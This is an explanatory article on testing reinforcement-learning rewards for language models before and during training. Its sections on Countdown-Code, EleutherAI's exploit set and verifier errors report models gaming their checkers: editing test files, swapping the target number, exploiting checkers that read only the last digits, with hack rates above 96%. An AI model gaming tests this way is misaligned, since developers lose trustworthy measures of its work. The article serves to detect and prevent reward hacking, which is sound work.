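Training runs are expensive, so it helps to catch mistakes in a reward early. Developers can catch some before training by scoring a handful of outputs, and others during training by comparing the reward with a stricter one that isn't used to train the model. To find out whether partial credit helped, they have to compare finished models, sometimes including one trained on random rewards.

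### Ranking five known outputs

The easiest test, which requires no training, is to collect outputs of known quality, including at least one deliberate exploit, rank them by hand, and check whether the reward puts them in the same order.

Suppose the task is to write a function that decides whether a number is prime. The ten tests use the number 1, five composite numbers and four primes, and the reward is the pass rate. The table lists five programs from best to worst, in the developer's judgement.

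| Program | Tests passed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A. Correct | 10 | 1.0 |
| B. Tries every smaller divisor from 2 up, but calls 1 prime | 9 | 0.9 |
| C. Like B, but also tries the number itself as a divisor | 5 | 0.5 |
| D. Always answers "not prime" | 6 | 0.6 |
| E. Crashes | 0 | 0 |

Program D earns more than C, even though D makes no attempt at the problem and C is one small slip away from B. The other nine pairs are in the right order. This ordering error matters little in a rollout group that contains all five programs, because the mean reward is 0.6 and so D has an advantage of 0. If a weak policy writes only C, D and E, the mean is 0.37 and D gets the largest advantage.

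Giving the tests different positive weights cannot fix this, because D passes every test C passes and one more. The developer could instead give 0 to any program that fails all the primes or all the other numbers. C and D would then tie at 0, so training would no longer reinforce the constant answer.

An order test can also expose cases that a formula leaves out. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) describes a reward for medical questions that starts from a score of 1, 0 or −1 and subtracts two penalties. The formula covers right answers in the right format and wrong answers in either format, but it doesn't define a score for a right answer in the wrong format.

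The test finds only exploits the developer thinks to include, and it relies on the developer's own ranking. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward's ranking agrees with a person's preferences, and warns that the measure can mislead designers if those preferences do not reflect what the person believes.

### Eight checks from research on driving

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) develops eight checks for rewards and applies them to published work on self-driving cars. Failing any of the first four checks indicates a fault in the reward, while failing any of the last four is a warning. The examples in the table come from rewards for language models.

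| Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a way of working, with no guarantee that this is safe? | Points for code that merely runs |
| Does it rank outputs differently from people? | Program D above program C |
| Does it encourage too much or too little risk? | Pass rates that favour eight certain tests over a good chance of ten |
| Have trained models found a loophole? | Full marks for putting every word in every group |
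| Does it leave out something important? | Medical checklists with few penalties for errors |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | Separate execution and judge marks for one correct query |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | Choosing among 50 reward functions by their results |
| Is its published description incomplete? | *MiMo*'s partly unpublished difficulty levels |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. They could calculate both scores for nine reward functions, and seven gave the crash a higher score.

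The third check concerns gambles, which a ranking of single outputs cannot assess. It finds the success probability p at which a risky attempt earns as much on average as a safe one:

reward for the safe result = p × reward for success + (1 − p) × reward for failure

In the earlier example, an agent can either always pass eight of ten tests or try an approach that passes all ten if it works but only two if it fails. If the reward is the pass rate and p is the probability that the approach works, the two choices have equal expected reward when 0.8 = p + 0.2(1 − p), so p is 0.75. The reward favours the safe failure unless the other approach works more than 75% of the time. For the nine driving rewards, Knox and colleagues converted p into a distance driven per collision. By their rough estimate, none of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old.

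A developer can test for a suspected loophole by taking an output that shows the bad behaviour, changing it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and scoring both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward probably encourages the behaviour.

### Rewards tuned by trial and error

All eight driving teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the trained policy looked satisfactory. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) examined the consequences of this practice in a small grid world. The agent has 200 steps and should be hungry for as few of them as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so it consists of four numbers.

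The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. They then changed one training setting and ranked the rewards again. If there are no ties, Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order. It is 0.8 for the five programs above. For the grid-world rankings it was between 0.04 and 0.12, so a reward that worked well under one setting was hardly more likely than any other to work well under the next. Across four algorithms, with 107 rewards, it ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

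Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning to design a reward for this task. All but one added shaping, although the available algorithms could learn without it. In 53% of cases, the best policy under the submitted reward was wrong for at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, collecting 0.3 at most steps. An order test therefore has to score whole attempts, because a reward that ranks single steps sensibly can still rank whole attempts wrongly.

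These results come from one toy task, but the Nanjing comparison of pass-rate and binary rewards showed a milder form of the same dependence. Pass-rate rewards had an early lead that was much smaller under RLOO than under GRPO.

### A distance between two rewards

Two rewards can give different numbers and still favour the same behaviour, for example if one doubles the other or adds potential-based shaping. Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed a distance called EPIC that ignores such differences. The first stage converts each reward R to a standard form:

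C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E for the average over them. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R changes the average by exactly the opposite amount, so the potential cancels. The second stage measures the correlation ρ between the two standard forms:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Computing it requires no training, but to judge whether a reward is right, a developer needs a trusted reward to compare it with.

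In Gleave and colleagues' experiments, a learned reward's distance from the true reward predicted how well policies trained on it did. However, Skalse and colleagues (2023) prove in *STARC* that a small distance under metrics like EPIC does not guarantee a small loss relative to the range of results policies can achieve.

Nobody appears to have published an EPIC comparison of checker-based rewards for language models. The nearest example is *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), where models that process images and text supply the rewards for control tasks. One obstacle is that EPIC's first stage uses random pairs of states. In text generation, the next state must be the current text plus one token, so almost every random pair is an impossible transition. A related problem, described in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe et al.,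 2022), is that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions unlike those in their training data, where the values are inaccurate.

If the only reward comes at the end, a developer can correlate two rewards over the same set of outputs. This would not have caught the mistake in the prime-number example, because swapping the scores of C and D corrects the order but gives a reward at a distance of only 0.09 from the original.

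### A stricter reward kept out of training

Once training begins, the policy may produce outputs that nobody thought to test. Developers can score these with a second, stricter check, without using its results to update the policy. This only works for tasks where the stricter check is reliable and practical to run.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a task built for this purpose. The model must use arithmetic to combine a few numbers into a target. It receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can change both. The training reward is 1 if the test in the file the model returns passes. The hidden reward is 1 only if the answer solves the original problem. An attempt that earns the training reward but not the hidden reward counts as a hack.

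Two of eight models learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. One of them left the test unchanged and replaced the target with a number it could reach. A hidden check that restored only the test file would miss the replaced target if the test read it from the solution file.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which were hacks. Afterwards, some of them also learned to hack during reinforcement learning, and one reached a hacking rate of 96.3%.

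In July 2026, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, used the task to test a remedy. They defined the hack rate as

hack rate = average training reward − average hidden reward

They first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on demonstrations, 10% of which were hacks. Ordinary reinforcement learning then produced hack rates above 96%, even with a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. Their method multiplies the test result by a second network's estimate of the probability that the output is a demonstration. It cut the hack rate to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. The hidden reward also revealed a brief burst of hacking around step 30, which a check of only the final model would have missed.

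A difference between averages can understate hacking. If 10% of attempts are hacks and another 4% solve the problem but damage the test file so that the tests fail, the measured hacking rate is 6%. Counting hacks individually, as Khalifa and colleagues did, avoids this.

Few real tasks have an exact hidden reward. For medical checklists, the exploitation rate was measured using a panel of stronger models instead. The access-rule experiments deliberately degraded an exact checker so that the original could serve as the hidden reward.

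### What the training record cannot reveal

Without a second check, a developer sees only the checker's verdicts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse what can go wrong when the checker accepts every correct output and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of outputs it accepts and q the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The share of correct outputs is then p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while q rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward improves but correct outputs fall from 40% to 36%. In general, correctness falls while the reward rises when

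p × (growth of q) > (1 − q) × (growth of p)

The researchers also derive when q itself grows. Let g_C, g_W and g_R be the average log-probability gradients of correct outputs, wrongly accepted outputs and rejected outputs. In idealised training with very small steps, q grows exactly when

(g_W − g_C) · (g_C − g_R) + q‖g_W − g_C‖² > 0

The second term is never negative and increases with q, so hacking can lead to more hacking. The first term is positive if the direction that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours wrongly accepted outputs over correct ones. If the first term is negative enough, it stops hacking from growing.

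Moya and colleagues then prove that the training record alone cannot show whether any of this is happening. Two tasks can have the same checker even if everything it accepts is correct in one task and some of it is wrong in the other. Because the verdicts are the same, the rewards, updates and logs follow the same distribution, so a monitor that uses only this record must raise the alarm equally often in both. For the same reason, no correction based on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct outputs.

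The proof does not rule out monitors with other knowledge of the task. A developer who knows the hardware's limits can recognise an impossible speedup, and someone who reads the code may notice that it never attempts the problem.

Audits provide such knowledge directly, by checking whether particular accepted outputs are correct. Moya and colleagues use the audit results to change the update. They take the direction that makes the wrong outputs found by the audits less likely, then remove any part of it that would change the overall acceptance rate. Every drop in hacks therefore comes with an equal gain in correct outputs, at least for a small step. This guarantee holds if the audits cover every kind of wrong output the policy produces.

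The test used a model with 0.5 billion parameters that had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The checker read only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a wrong answer whose last two digits were correct.

| Training | Correct outputs on test prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.2% |
| GRPO with audits of all accepted outputs | 97.2% |
| GRPO with audits of a quarter of accepted outputs | 95.2% |

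The checker accepted 99.4% of the outputs from ordinary GRPO. The experiment made hacking unusually easy, and the audits were always right. Auditing a quarter of accepted outputs could also be expensive. With 1,024 rollouts per update and half of them accepted, each update would require 128 audits.

If 3% of accepted outputs are wrong, checking a random sample of 100 will reveal at least one error about 95% of the time. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, concludes that whether the policy can learn to trigger a checker's errors matters more to the harm they cause than how often they occur. One model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark when training reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. In another study, a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to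 0.6%.

### When a model does not find the exploit

Low hacking rates in a trial run may mean that the reward is sound, or only that the model tested did not find the reward's weakness. The research group EleutherAI encountered this problem while building a test set for reward hacking. Its report, *Investigating reward hacking*, describes about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own vulnerable checker, and a secure checker supplies the stricter reward. One exploit requires only a particular string in a comment, while another requires the program to alter the inputs the checker will use to compute the expected answers.

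In EleutherAI's experiments, Qwen 3 models learned reward hacking very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits, although the researchers had expected reinforcement learning to produce it. In one run, the gap between the weaker and stronger checkers' rewards grew only a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Part of that gap came from genuine attempts at the task with bugs that the weaker checker missed. A gap between the rewards shows that the weaker checker is accepting wrong outputs, but someone has to read those outputs to find out whether the model is exploiting the checker.

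The researchers then fine-tuned models on 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35%. When not asked, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. A reward that seems safe with one model may therefore fail with another of similar ability. Asking a model to attack the checker before training can reveal weaknesses that an ordinary run would not. Similarly, running a repair task's tests before and after the known fix exposes broken tests.

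### Comparing finished models

To show that partial credit helped, a developer also needs a run with a binary reward. Both runs should start from the same model and use the same tasks and the same total compute, including discarded rollouts and the time spent running checks. Matching the number of updates is not enough, because a pass-rate checker has to run more tests than a binary one. Booth and colleagues' results suggest that both rewards should also get the same number of tuning runs. The final comparison should measure how often each model fully solves new tasks, since the shaped reward favours the model trained on it.

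Removing one term at a time shows which parts of a reward matter. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, training on the test result alone led to hacking, while training on the second network's score alone led to little hacking but no real gain in accuracy. Only the combination did well. When they added the two scores instead of multiplying them, a hack could still earn credit for passing the test, and the results were worse.

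Removing one reward term at a time can give misleading results when terms interact. In SPRING's logic puzzles, removing a second term undid some of the damage from removing the first. Testing every combination of four terms would take 16 runs.

### Random rewards as a control

Even a clear gain over the starting model may have little to do with what the reward measures. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several rewards, some deliberately useless. The table shows the gain on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. The model solved 49.4% of them before this training.

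| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

On this model and benchmark, rewards based on correct answers gained only 7.7 points more than random rewards. The useless rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. On AIME 2025, a contest written after the models' training cutoff, rewards that did not use correct answers changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and rewards based on correct answers did clearly better.

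Rewards assigned by coin toss favor no particular answer, so their effects should cancel out on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's clipping, which can strengthen a model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code that it cannot run. Its answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without code 28.0%. Training with useless rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. This shift cannot explain the whole gain, because if accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code every time would have raised overall accuracy by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%.

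Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that useless rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) find that clipping makes outputs more predictable but that this alone does not improve accuracy. They also model how gains could occur without such contamination.

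The effect also appears in models other than Qwen. In Gupta and Joshi's *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), random rewards raised an OLMo-2 checkpoint from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% accuracy, even though random tokens had replaced the training questions. The gain depended on keeping the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause unresolved.

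A control run with random rewards shows how much a model gains without any information about correctness, and one with a format-only reward shows how much it gains by presenting answers in a way the checker can read. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu add a control that needs less compute, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model when the untrained model is given a better prompt. Gupta and Joshi recommend testing more than one model family and using benchmarks newer than the model. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

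Partial credit needs a more specific control than a coin toss, which differs from it in both density and information. A developer could shuffle the partial scores among the rollouts in each group, so that each group keeps the same set of rewards but the scores no longer depend on which program passed more tests. If the shuffled reward worked as well as the original, the information in the partial scores would not explain the gain.
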